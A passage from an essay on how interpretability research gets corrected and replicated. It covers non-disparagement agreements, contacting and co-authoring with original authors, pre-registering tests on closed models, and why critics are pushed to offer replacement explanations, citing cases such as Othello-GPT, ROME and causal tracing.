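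Companies can also invite criticism. Anthropic published comments from outside researchers alongside *Towards Monosemanticity*, including Nanda's report of a partial replication, so readers could see the outside evidence on the same page as the paper. The drawback is that the company decides whom to ask and what to print.

Employees often know a method's weaknesses best, but they may not be free to discuss them. In another post, zroe1 notes that Goodfire had drawn criticism for non-disparagement agreements its employees had signed, and asks other AI safety organisations to say whether they use such agreements. Whether an agreement covers scientific criticism depends on its wording, but even an ambiguous one could discourage a former employee from publishing a correction.

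### Dealing with the original authors

Most of the correctors discussed so far spoke to the original team before publishing, and zroe1's readers suggested the same. An email can quickly separate two situations that look identical from outside. If the method works but depends on a detail that the paper left out, such as a learning rate or the exact position of a token, the paper needs better documentation. If the result holds only in the narrow setting that the team tested, the paper needs a correction. A replicator who can't tell which situation applies may announce a failure that is really their own bug.

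Contacting authors also has drawbacks. They may answer slowly or not at all, and a critic who waits for their agreement in effect gives them a veto. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, which sets out how one replication group intends to work, offers a reasonable compromise. The group takes the authors' feedback seriously but states its concerns directly, and if they still disagree, it attaches the authors' comment to its report. The group expects most replications to find that everything works apart from one or two very minor issues, so a report from it shouldn't by itself suggest that something is wrong.

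Inviting an original author to become a co-author brings in knowledge that the paper may not contain, and readers are more likely to accept a correction that an original author has signed. But the correction is no longer fully independent, and its wording may be gentler. For example, someone who read that the new Othello-GPT results "do not contradict" the earlier paper could miss that one of its conclusions no longer held. In the dispute over group multiplication, Stander and colleagues avoided these problems by consulting members of the original team but writing the paper without them.

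For a claim about a closed model, such as the one about introspection in Claude, co-authorship with the company may be the only way to run the decisive test. It would be sensible for both sides to publish the test, and what each result would mean, before anyone runs it. That would prevent the critics from changing their standard afterwards and the company from hiding an unwelcome result unnoticed.

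### Why a better explanation earns more credit

Reviewers usually reward novelty, and NeurIPS concedes that reproductions do badly by that standard because they offer no new architecture, dataset or record score. Researchers can get round this by adding something new to their criticism, as many well-remembered corrections did. Nanda and colleagues offered a simpler description of the Othello board, Gupta and colleagues offered a version of ROME that didn't collapse, and Minder and colleagues offered a crosscoder with fewer false labels. Wiegman's team also ended its reproduction with a new account of the attention heads.

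This preference is partly justified. A replacement gives readers something to use and often strengthens the criticism. It was easier to believe that the board was not "nonlinear in an essential way" once somebody had edited it by adding a single direction. A failed probe or a poor score alone might just mean that the critic had made a mistake.

But finding the right answer can be much harder than showing that the existing one is wrong. Hase and colleagues didn't need to know where GPT-J stores its facts to show that causal tracing doesn't predict where an edit will work. If reviewers had insisted that they find out, the field might have waited years for a result it could use immediately. Critics who feel they need a replacement explanation may also overstate it, as happened with the coset account of group multiplication, which turned out to describe only part of the mechanism.
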